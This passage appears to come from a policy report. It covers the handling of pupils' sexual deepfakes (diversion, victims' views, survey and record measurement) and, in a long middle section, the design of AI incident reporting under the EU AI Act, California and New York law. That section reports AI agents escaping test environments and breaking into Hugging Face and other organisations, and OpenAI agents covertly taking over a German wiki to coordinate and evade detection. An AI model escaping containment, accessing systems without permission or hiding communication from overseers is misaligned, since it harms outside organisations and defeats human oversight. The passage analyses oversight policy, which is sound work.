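Written eligibility rules limit how far an official's mood or prejudice decides a case. For sexual deepfakes, the rules could cover the number of victims, how far the boy spread the pictures, whether he threatened anyone, and whether he continued after a warning. Access to diversion is uneven. The Youth Justice Legal Centre reports that in 2025, 53 percent of White children's cases ended in diversion involving a youth justice service, compared with 27 percent of Black children's. Some of that gap reflects different offences. The Youth Endowment Fund reports that Black and minority ethnic children are 9 percent less likely to get an out-of-court outcome after accounting for offence type, though its measure is not quite the same as the Centre's.

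The most direct protection against net-widening is to bar cases that officials would have dropped. NCRC's *Best Practices in Juvenile Diversion* (2023) recommends diverting only young people who would otherwise have faced a more severe sanction. But an official who wants to use the programme can always say he would have charged the boy. A firmer rule would require the prosecutor to decide whether to charge, and write down the evidence and reasons, before anyone mentions diversion. In the invented county, that should keep out most of the 30 extra pupils. It would also exclude a few who needed help, which is another reason to offer counselling outside the justice system.

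A pupil should also be able to decline diversion without being worse off than if the programme did not exist. This depends on the bar for offering diversion. Refusing only returns a boy to the original charge if the prosecutor had already decided to bring it, but if the prosecutor would have dropped the case, the threat of a charge penalises him for saying no. The Youth Endowment Fund describes English deferred cautions and prosecutions as voluntary but says that a child who declines can get a formal caution, which is fair only if the child would have been cautioned anyway. Under the Home Office guidance, a child who seems to have broken the conditions of a caution first gets a chance to explain or to catch up. A programme for pupils should offer at least that before a missed session leads to court.

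A pupil's record should be deleted automatically. In Philadelphia's scheme the prosecutor's office applies for deletion, which helps because many people would never apply themselves. Deletion also has to cover the police file. Mears and colleagues warn that American police keep and share records of their contacts with children even when the court's own record is clean. There is a case for waiting before deleting the record, since a second girl may come forward and the police will want to know about the first. A county could delete the record after two years without another report, and keep anonymous counts so that researchers can still study the programme.

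The girl in the picture should have a say before anyone decides. In England and Wales, the Victims' Code entitles her to be asked for her views and to be told the outcome and the reasons for it. She cannot veto the decision, and officials do not have to wait indefinitely if they cannot reach her. Her views are probably most useful on the conditions, because she will know whether she shares a bus with the boy and whether she would welcome an apology or would rather never hear from him.

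### Whether mild handling fails victims

Many victims and their families will still see diversion as letting the boy off. A girl who learns that he has been sent on a course may conclude that the adults did not take what he did to her seriously. Other pupils may conclude the same and make similar pictures. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a young person who feels he "got away with it" may carry on.

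Some evidence supports the objection. The Youth Justice Board describes a 2025 inspection that found services varied widely in whether they contacted victims early enough to influence the decision. The inspection also found that services were weak at considering a victim's safety when she did not want to take part. The Board says little is known about whether victims feel safer after diversion, and that the evidence gap is greatest for children.

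Supporters of diversion answer that victims often prefer diversion that includes restorative justice. Davis Vanguard's *Report Finds Restorative Justice Programs Outperform Traditional Juvenile Court* (2026) summarises a report by The Sentencing Project, which found that such programmes reduced reoffending and left victims more satisfied than court did. The Sentencing Project campaigns against heavy use of imprisonment, and its report covers youth offending in general, so the findings do not settle the doubts some American teachers had about using restorative justice for sexual deepfakes.

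Prosecution often gives victims less than they expect. The Lancaster prosecution was hard on the girls and ended in probation and community service. A diversion programme could require community service within weeks. Police can also do a lot to help a girl without charging anyone. The College of Policing tells officers to make anyone who keeps his phone delete the images and prove he has done so. If police seize a phone and the pictures have spread, officers can add the pictures to a national database whose records technology companies use to stop copies from circulating.

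This response works for a boy who made one picture, admits it and stops. It is much weaker for one who has targeted many girls, threatened them or carried on after a warning, because a course gives the girls little protection if he does it again. Those cases should go to a prosecutor. For the rest, a programme could ask each girl three months later whether the pictures had reappeared and whether she felt safe at school. If many felt unsafe, that would be a reason to change the conditions, even if hardly any of the boys had reoffended.

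## Designing incident reporting to a regulator

When a boy makes a sexual deepfake, governments increasingly hold the company that supplied the software responsible too. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited companies from marketing AI systems that are intended to make such images, or that foreseeably make them for lack of reasonable safeguards.

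A person harmed by an AI-generated picture can complain about the company, but when an AI system misbehaves inside the company that built it, the staff may be the only people who know. The EU and two American states have therefore passed laws that require AI companies to report certain failures. This is harder than asking a teacher to report a pupil, because the regulator may punish the company that files the report.

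### What a reporting rule has to settle

The hardest part of defining a reportable incident is deciding what to do about near misses, events that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent gets out of its test environment and opens files on another firm's server before staff shut it down. Nobody is hurt and the files are unimportant. A rule that covers only deaths and large losses will miss this event, but one that covers any unexpected behaviour will produce a huge number of reports, because testers deliberately give agents chances to misbehave.

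Reporting deadlines involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A regulator that hears of an incident within a day can warn other firms while the danger lasts, but the company will not yet know what went wrong. A rule can address this by requiring a short notice early and a full report later. The deadline's starting point also matters, because if the deadline runs only from when the company establishes the cause, the company can delay its report by investigating slowly.

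Companies can report incidents to a regulator with the power to fine or to a body that only studies reports. A regulator can order a company to stop what it is doing, but the company's lawyers will go over every sentence of the report before submitting it. Companies will probably tell more, and speak more frankly, to a body that cannot punish them, but that body has to persuade someone else to act.

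Reports may describe security holes that nobody has fixed yet, so publishing them at once would help attackers. If the reports stay secret for good, other companies may repeat the mistakes they describe, and the public cannot judge whether the regulator acted on them. Publishing them later without names is a common compromise.

The rule must also specify whether the regulator may use a report against the company that wrote it. If reports can be used this way, companies have a reason to disclose little. If the company gets complete immunity, it could escape liability for a reckless test by reporting it quickly. A narrower protection bars the regulator from relying on the report itself but lets it act on evidence from other sources.

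### The rules in December 2026

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
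| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Set by each country; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | August 2026, but with little effect yet |
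| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
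| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

Under the AI Act, "high-risk" systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the reporting deadline runs from when the company that made the system, or in some cases the one using it, becomes aware of the incident. The maker can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate, but must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to act. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the authority's measures can include a recall, a withdrawal from the market or a ban, so a company that files a report takes a commercial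 risk.

Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists it as in force. But the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The EU's amending regulation also leaves out most systems already on the market by those dates, unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards. Article 73 therefore seems to cover almost nothing for now.

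The official guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft in late September of that year (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but a final version does not appear to have followed by early December 2026. Companies need a final version because, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. For instance, the Act does not specify how much harm to property is "serious".

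The relevant duty today is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 sets no specific deadline, but most leading companies have signed a Code of Practice that does. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the reports do not go to the public.

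California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The agent in the invented example caused neither, so its developer would probably not have to report the incident to California. The clause on deception might apply if the agent had tricked the developer's monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception.

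New York's legislature passed a broader bill that covered some evidence of increased danger where no harm had occurred, including a model acting without a user's request. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments kept New York's shorter deadline but dropped the provision that would have captured more near misses.

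None of these regimes appears to have published a count of reports. California exempts individual reports from its public-records law but must publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027. In Europe, the AI Office gave its Advisory Forum a briefing in November that covered incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but people outside the forum learn very little from such a briefing.

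Incident counts taken from the news are a poor substitute for reports to a regulator. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The OECD's automated monitor has at least three entries on this, so adding up its entries would count one event at least three times. The entries also differ in their details. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the event to spring 2024, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with an attack on another company.

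### Persuasion before punishment

A regulator that receives a report has to decide how forcefully to respond. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. They pictured the options as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where officials advise and negotiate. The next levels are warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal charges and, at the top, loss of the licence to operate.

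One argument for starting at the bottom is that talking is cheaper than litigation. Another is that firms that expect punishment become defensive and hide things, while many will comply with a reasonable request. But persuasion works badly if a firm knows it will face no worse consequence, so the regulator needs a severe sanction in reserve. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on tit for tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player begins by cooperating, retaliates when the other side cheats, and goes back to cooperating when the other side does.

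A company's conduct after an incident should therefore matter a great deal. A company that reports promptly and fixes the fault should stay near the base of the pyramid even if the incident was alarming, while one that conceals a smaller incident should move up quickly. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to see what the regulator sees, because a regulator that negotiates in private can become too friendly with the firms. That check is hard to apply in Europe, where incident reports are secret.

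Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that climbing the pyramid one step at a time may be inappropriate where the risk is catastrophic, and that a regulator may need to go straight to the upper levels. This is a good objection for AI in particular, because a warning letter is a risky way to find out whether a company intends to cooperate if its next test could do enormous damage. But the objection applies more to orders to stop than to fines. A regulator can halt a dangerous test on the first day and still be lenient about penalties for a company that reported it.

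### How disclosures became possible cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, on 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported. Two days later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press reported that an association of small technology companies called the timing of the OpenAI incident "an uncomfortable coincidence".

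The reporting duty in Article 55 had already applied for a year, but the Commission had few ways to enforce it. Since 2 August, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A disclosure that could previously have led to a request for cooperation could now lead to a penalty.

The Commission's first steps resembled the bottom of the pyramid. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that when the first information requests became public in September, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers had not received one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according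 to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews's reporting. Virkkunen said the requests to leading developers covered security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The investigations were still a reported plan, and nobody had found that either company broke the law. If proceedings open, the companies will be able to see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine, under procedures that Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing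 Act* sets out.

It is hard to say whether the Commission is following Ayres and Braithwaite's advice. If it is escalating because the companies' answers lacked detail, then it is. If it is escalating because the incidents were frightening, the two companies that disclosed them will face an investigation, while any company that kept quiet about a similar incident will not. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, and other companies may assume the second. The Commission could help by explaining, when it opens or closes a case, how much weight it gave to the company's own disclosure.

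The disclosures also reached bodies other than the EU AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an Axios report that on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents. It also notes that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, a suit OpenAI calls completely without merit. A promise of leniency from one regulator would not have protected either company from the others.

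### Whether the Act reaches a test that goes wrong

The companies' strongest defence may be that these were tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to this activity. Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one the company had put into service.

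A Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but arguing that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Act could also be enforced by treating the escape as evidence that the company had assessed its risks badly during internal research.

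The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this limit helps the Commission less than the wording suggests. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and neither company meant to run one, even if an agent loose on another company's servers might seem to fit the phrase. Timing could also be disputed, since both disclosures came before the power to fine existed.

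Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The Commission has the better policy argument, because a company whose agent breaks into someone else's system has harmed an outsider whatever stage the product was at. Scannell's reading of the text is still plausible, and a court may have to decide between them. A legislature writing a new law could avoid the dispute by making the duty depend on who the incident affects.

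### The aviation alternative

American aviation has a channel for reporting mistakes that is separate from the body that punishes them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier after misunderstanding the same approach procedure. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

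The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that licensed them and could penalise them. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, remove the names and send warnings to the FAA and the industry.

Pilots who report a violation get limited protection. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement case unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it will waive the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has no violation on record from the previous five years. It can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

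The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives more than 8,000, or around 100,000 a year. It has received over two million in all. People will evidently use a protected channel heavily, but it is unclear how much of the growth came from the protection, because air traffic and awareness of the scheme also grew. NASA warns that the reports can't be used to work out how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

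Aviation's incident reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. Pilots report their own mistakes to protect their licences, while an AI company reports on behalf of thousands of staff and may forbid them to report separately. Removing names also works much less well in AI than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly the same routes. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so engineers at a rival could often guess whose agent was involved. Hacking another organisation may also be a crime, so a scheme that excluded crimes, as aviation's does, might not protect a company after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

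Aviation's voluntary channel also supplements compulsory ones. Airlines must report accidents to a separate investigator, and crashes are hard to conceal. NASA's scheme therefore adds reports of near misses to a system that already records accidents. An AI regulator that offered only a voluntary channel would lack compulsory reports of serious incidents.

### Where reports are likely to be missing or misleading

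Narrow definitions of a reportable incident have already left a gap. The German wiki episode produced no measurable harm, and The Next Web observed that it does not fit cleanly into any category in the EU's code. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. Euronews (2026), however, described misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend, as something companies must report under the EU rules.

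OpenAI reported the wiki to the Commission anyway. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a compliance training firm's site, suggests that reporting carried little risk because signatories to the Code of Practice agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". News coverage may have influenced the decision more. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed before or after the story came out.

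Near-miss reports will probably be scarce. Hennis found that the AI Act never mentions near misses. The Code mentions them three times, as something for companies to consider when they identify risks or revise their own safety documents, but does not require companies to report them. According to Euronews's account of their October meeting, the Commission's scientific advisers have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, which is inherently difficult to check.

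Companies' incentives point the same way. Leaving aside conscience and reputation, a company will report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance that silence comes to light × cost if it does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an incident costs a company €10 million in legal work, lost business and possible fines, and that being caught not reporting it costs €50 million. The company will report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. If its AI agent hacked another company, the victim will often notice, so exposure is likely and the company will report. But if staff stopped the agent at the last moment, the chance of exposure might be 5 percent. Staying silent then has an expected cost of €2.5 million, so the company will report only if reporting costs less than that.

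Another prediction from the same calculation is that voluntary disclosure could fall. If formal investigations become the usual result of a disclosure and raise its cost to €30 million, the company will report only when the chance of exposure is above 60 percent. It would start hiding every incident with a chance of exposure between 20 and 60 percent. There is no sign of this yet. After the Commission's powers had begun, OpenAI responded to the wiki story by promising a framework for disclosing more.

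A regulator can also make silence more expensive by raising the chance of exposure. The Commission has opened a whistleblower tool, Fortune reported shortly before the new powers began. If employees' tips raised the chance of exposure for a near miss from 5 to 25 percent, the expected cost of silence would be €12.5 million. That is more than the original €10 million cost of reporting, so the company would report. This works only if staff know about the incident and trust the tool, and it does not make the company's report more candid.

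Some regulators may face the opposite problem and receive too many trivial reports, though this is still hypothetical for AI incidents. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton. On its own, that would cover ordinary faults in most software. The definition also requires the event to lead to serious harm, directly or indirectly, which should exclude most of these faults. But "indirectly" is vague, and a cautious compliance department may report whatever it cannot rule out, as Amazon did with the CyberTipline.

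Even a small surge in reports would strain the AI Office. Agence Europe reported before the office's powers began that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the Commission has since been adding 38 people to monitor companies. According to act legal, the rules already let companies file fewer reports by grouping similar incidents in one report, if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident.

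The harms regulators hear about will also influence which ones they look for. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Euronews (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should not focus only on cyberattacks and loss of control. This too is a prediction, and the early evidence is mixed. The Commission is reportedly planning investigations into those two risks, but its first information requests also covered copyright.

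The timing of reporting duties makes the imbalance worse. A company whose agent breaks into a server may already have to report it, while a company whose credit-scoring system wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group may have no incident-reporting duty under the AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest. For several years, readers of European incident reports may therefore conclude that AI mostly causes security problems, because those are the incidents that companies have to report.

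The reporting form can also narrow the account of a single incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) noted that a draft of the EU's code asked companies for a chain of events and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not yet described how to do such an analysis. A company could name only a wrongly configured test environment as the cause. It would have little reason to add that managers had shortened the safety review to meet a launch date, although that might be the more useful lesson for everyone else.

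### Why a voluntary channel is not enough

The wiki episode is a strong argument against dropping penalties and relying on companies' goodwill, even if penalties discourage candour. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before disclosing it publicly, according to Hennis, and outside researchers revealed it. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for wider laws that would make such incidents public whichever company was involved.

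Voluntary systems also make companies that disclose incidents look worse than those that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic look more accident-prone than competitors that have disclosed nothing, but outsiders can't tell whether those competitors have had fewer incidents or only disclosed fewer. Requiring all companies to report removes part of that disadvantage.

The better design is probably a compulsory channel for harm to outsiders and a protected one for near misses. Companies should have to report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's systems without permission, even if the company was testing it or no one can put a price on the damage. A first notice could be due within three days of the company learning of the incident, with the analysis to follow. Failing to report should cost a company much more than the incident itself would have, so that it can't save money by keeping quiet.

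Companies should report near misses to a body that cannot fine anyone, perhaps a government institute that already tests AI models. Removing names will not hide a company from people who know the industry, so the law has to protect it by barring the use of the report as evidence, including by other regulators in the same country. Employees should also be able to report directly. To limit trivial reports, the duty to report could cover only cases in which a system got past a barrier that the company also relies on outside the test. This would include an agent that defeats the company's ordinary security, even if someone stopped it before it did any harm, but not one that breaks out of an enclosure made weak to see whether it would try.

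## Telling a change in behaviour from a change in recording

A regulator that receives twice as many incident reports as last year cannot tell from the total whether AI systems are failing more often or companies are disclosing more. Similarly, if a school's cases rise after it opens a hotline, pupils may be doing more harm, people may be reporting harm that used to go unreported, or staff may be using a new name for an old kind of case. If cases fall, pupils may be doing less harm or hiding it more effectively.

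### What a case count is made of

The number of cases on file is the product of three quantities:

recorded cases = incidents × share noticed × share referred

Incidents are all the harmful acts that happened, whether or not anyone in authority knows about them. The share noticed is the proportion of incidents that someone who could act, such as a teacher or a platform's moderator, learns about. The share referred is the proportion of noticed incidents that lead to a referral. The invented figures below show a district before and after it trains its staff and opens a hotline.

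| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 900 | × 0.9 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Share referred | 10% | 25% | × 2.5 |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 90 | × 4.5 |

Records rise by 350 percent while harm falls by 10 percent. A local newspaper would probably report that deepfakes had more than quadrupled, and the district might close a hotline that was working. Records can also fall while harm rises. If pupils switch to disappearing messages, incidents could rise to 1,200 while the share noticed drops to 10 percent. If one in ten of the noticed incidents is referred, the district would record 12 cases instead of 20 and might conclude that harm had fallen.

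A district that logs every case its staff notice can work out part of this. Its log would show 200 cases before and 360 after, so it would know that the share referred had risen from 10 to 25 percent. But it could not tell whether staff noticed 80 percent more cases because incidents had risen by that much or because staff had become much better at spotting them. To separate the two, it would need a measure of incidents that doesn't depend on staff noticing them.

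The formula assumes that every record is a real incident and that staff count each incident once. False positives violate the first assumption. Whether the second holds depends on the unit counted, because a boy who makes pictures of 59 girls could be one case or 59. If a school switches from counting boys to counting girls, its case count will jump immediately.

Reclassification is easier to check. Suppose a school logs 60 cases of bullying and 10 of sexual images one year, then 45 and 25 the next. The total is still 70, so staff may have logged 15 cases as sexual images that they would previously have logged as bullying. England's safeguarding guidance of September 2026 could easily produce a shift like this. A school can test for it by reclassifying a sample of the first year's files under the new rules.

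A channel can also reduce harm without reducing the number of incidents. If a hotline gets a picture deleted on the first day instead of the tenth, fewer people see it, but the incident count stays the same. The number of victims and the time until removal are therefore worth recording alongside the number of incidents.

### McMahon's critique of net-widening research

In *Net-Widening*, McMahon (1990) re-examined several key studies and argued that researchers who study net-widening have often misread official counts. In McMahon's view, the studies' accounts of trends in imprisonment were often partial, and they obscured fundamental differences between prison and probation data.

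A hypothetical county shows how a count of people under official control on a given day can differ from a count of people sentenced in a year. The county jails 1,000 people a year for a month each, so about 83 are in jail on a typical day. It then starts giving half of them a year's probation instead. A typical day now finds about 42 people in jail and 500 on probation, so the number under official control seems to have risen more than sixfold. The net is stronger for those on probation, because their supervision lasts longer than jail did, but it is no wider, because the county is still sentencing the same 1,000 people a year.

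A short baseline can be just as misleading. Suppose a court's juvenile cases have risen from 80 to 90 to 100 over three years, so 110 would be expected next. A diversion programme then opens, and the next year there are 95 court cases and 15 diversions. The total of 110 matches the earlier trend, so all 15 diverted pupils may otherwise have gone to court. But in the test Prichard describes, which adds court cases and diversions together, the rise from 100 to 110 would look like net-widening.

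McMahon also objected on political grounds that critical criminologists had come to believe "nothing works" in reforming the justice system, as earlier researchers had concluded about reforming offenders. If every alternative to prison only extends official control, there is no reason to try one. McMahon's later work on Ontario after the Second World War documented a fall in imprisonment while alternatives to it were expanding.

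The critique is a good reason to doubt many older findings, but it doesn't show that net-widening is rare. Better evidence can reveal it, as the fall in dismissals under Philadelphia's diversion scheme did. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Evaluating Prosecutor-Led Diversion Programs* (Nguyen and Tallon, 2024), researchers should compare case outcomes before and after a programme opens for everyone eligible, including people who never enter it. They also need a comparison group that the programme does not cover. The guide illustrates the method with simulated figures.

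| Outcome, per 100 cases | Eligible, before | Eligible, after | Ineligible, before | Ineligible, after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| Dismissed | 65 | 50 | 50 | 53 | −18 |
| Convicted | 35 | 20 | 50 | 47 | −12 |

Dismissals fell by 15 among eligible people but rose by 3 among ineligible people, so the programme's estimated effect is 18 fewer dismissals. Of the 30 people diverted, 18 would otherwise have had their cases dismissed and 12 would have been convicted. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put both numbers at 15, understating how many people were diverted whose cases would otherwise have been dismissed. This method, differences-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the programme.

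To use this method on a school hotline, a district would need several years of figures from before the hotline opened and a set of similar schools without one. The district would also have to follow cases through every stage, from a talk or a suspension to a police visit, a course or a charge, because a reporting channel can change what schools themselves do, as school police changed schools' use of suspensions.

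Random assignment gives a more reliable comparison. In the Manhattan Court Employment Project, an early American diversion scheme, researchers set secret quotas for randomly chosen periods. Eligible people entered the programme until it reached its quota, and the rest went through the ordinary process. Nguyen and Tallon report that rearrest rates did not differ significantly between the two groups over one or two years. A district could similarly draw lots to decide which schools get a hotline first. Every school would eventually get one, which should make the lottery easier to defend to parents.

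Even with a good comparison group, changes in recording can distort the results in two ways. When diversion replaces convictions, reconvictions fall even if behaviour doesn't change, so the guide suggests counting reconvictions and new diversions together. If people who finish a programme have their cases expunged, its successes disappear from the court records that researchers rely on, which makes the programme look worse than it is.

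A comparison group also can't show whether more incidents happened or more were noticed. Schools with a hotline may record more cases than schools without one even though their pupils are making fewer deepfakes. Researchers therefore also need to survey pupils anonymously in both groups.

### What the surveys of sexual deepfakes measure

Most existing surveys ask people what they have heard about rather than what has happened to them. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) surveyed American students, teachers and parents about the 2023–24 school year. Fifteen percent of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake that depicted someone associated with their school. The report multiplied this by the 15.32 million students in public high schools to get 2.3 million, which is an estimate of how many students had heard of such a deepfake, not of the number of victims or images.

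The difficulty with the survey is that one picture in a school of 1,000 could produce hundreds of yes answers. The sample of 1,316 students was large enough to keep the sampling error on that 15 percent to about two points either way, according to the methodology published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), the digital rights group that ran the survey.

A survey by Thorn, an American child-protection charity, came closer to measuring victims. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 10 percent of teenagers said they personally knew someone who had been targeted with a deepfake nude, and 6 percent said it had happened to them. Thorn has described the better-known figure of one in eight inconsistently. Its data page, *Deepfake Nudes and Young People*, gives it as the share of all participants, including those over 17, who knew a victim. Its press release, *1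 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), applies it to teenagers, for whom the survey found one in ten.

Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* gives the results of a 2026 survey of teachers in England by the polling service Teacher Tapp. The "quarter" in the headline refers to secondary teachers. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) describes a survey of 500 UK head teachers by Aidos, a safeguarding platform with a commercial interest in the subject.

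| Who answered | What they were asked about | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| US high school students, 2024 | Hearing of a sexual deepfake linked to their school that year | 15% |
| US teachers of grades 6 to 12, 2024 | The same | 11% |
| US teenagers, published 2025 | Knowing someone targeted | 10% |
| US teenagers, published 2025 | Being targeted themselves | 6% |
| Secondary teachers in England, 2026 | Being aware of a pupil making a sexual image of another | 23% |
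| Primary teachers in England, 2026 | The same | 3% |
| UK head teachers, 2026 | Dealing with a pupil image that someone had misused, manipulated or used for blackmail | 49% |

The two teacher surveys don't show that deepfakes doubled between 2024 and 2026, because they cover different countries, and the American question was about images people had shared in one school year, while the English one was about pupils making them. The 49 percent figure from headteachers is even higher, partly because it includes ordinary photographs and blackmail by strangers.

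### Why awareness surveys overcount and records undercount

An awareness survey counts the people who heard of an incident, so its result depends heavily on how widely news spreads. Suppose there are 100 schools with 50 teachers each. If ten schools have one incident each and every teacher there hears of it, 500 of the 5,000 teachers say yes, or 10 percent. If 40 schools have one incident each but only five teachers in each school hear of it, 200 say yes, or 4 percent. The second case has four times as many incidents but less than half the awareness. Reading either percentage as the share of pupils harmed would greatly exaggerate the problem. A yes-or-no question also misses repeat incidents, because a teacher who has heard of six gives the same answer as a teacher who has heard of one.

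People also tend to report things more readily about others than about themselves. In a survey by Education Week (2024), 67 percent of educators believed that a deepfake had misled students, while 9 percent said they themselves had been misled by one. The survey was not about sexual images, but the gap is a reason for caution about any question that asks adults to guess at pupils' experience.

A new reporting channel can also raise awareness. Laird and colleagues found that 80 percent of teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school said the school had acted on the threat, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. Schools may act because an incident has happened, but teachers may also hear of an incident because the school holds a meeting about it. A district that publicises its hotline could therefore see both records and awareness rise, and wrongly treat each as confirming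 the other.

Official records, by contrast, undercount cases because some drop out at every stage. Thorn's data, as reported by Education Week (2025), suggest that 27 percent of young people who made deepfake nudes never shared them, so those victims may not know the pictures exist. This figure is rough because few participants admitted making any. Of the young people who had been targeted, 16 percent sought no support. One in ten of the American students who had heard of a sexual deepfake said the school never caught the person who shared it. Parents know even less, with 78 percent unaware of a deepfake of any kind at their child's school.

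Some cases are not referred to the police even after the school has caught someone. Among teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, 38 percent said the school had referred a student to the police. That figure cannot be used directly in the formula as the share of cases referred, because it is a percentage of teachers, and several of them may have been describing the same student.

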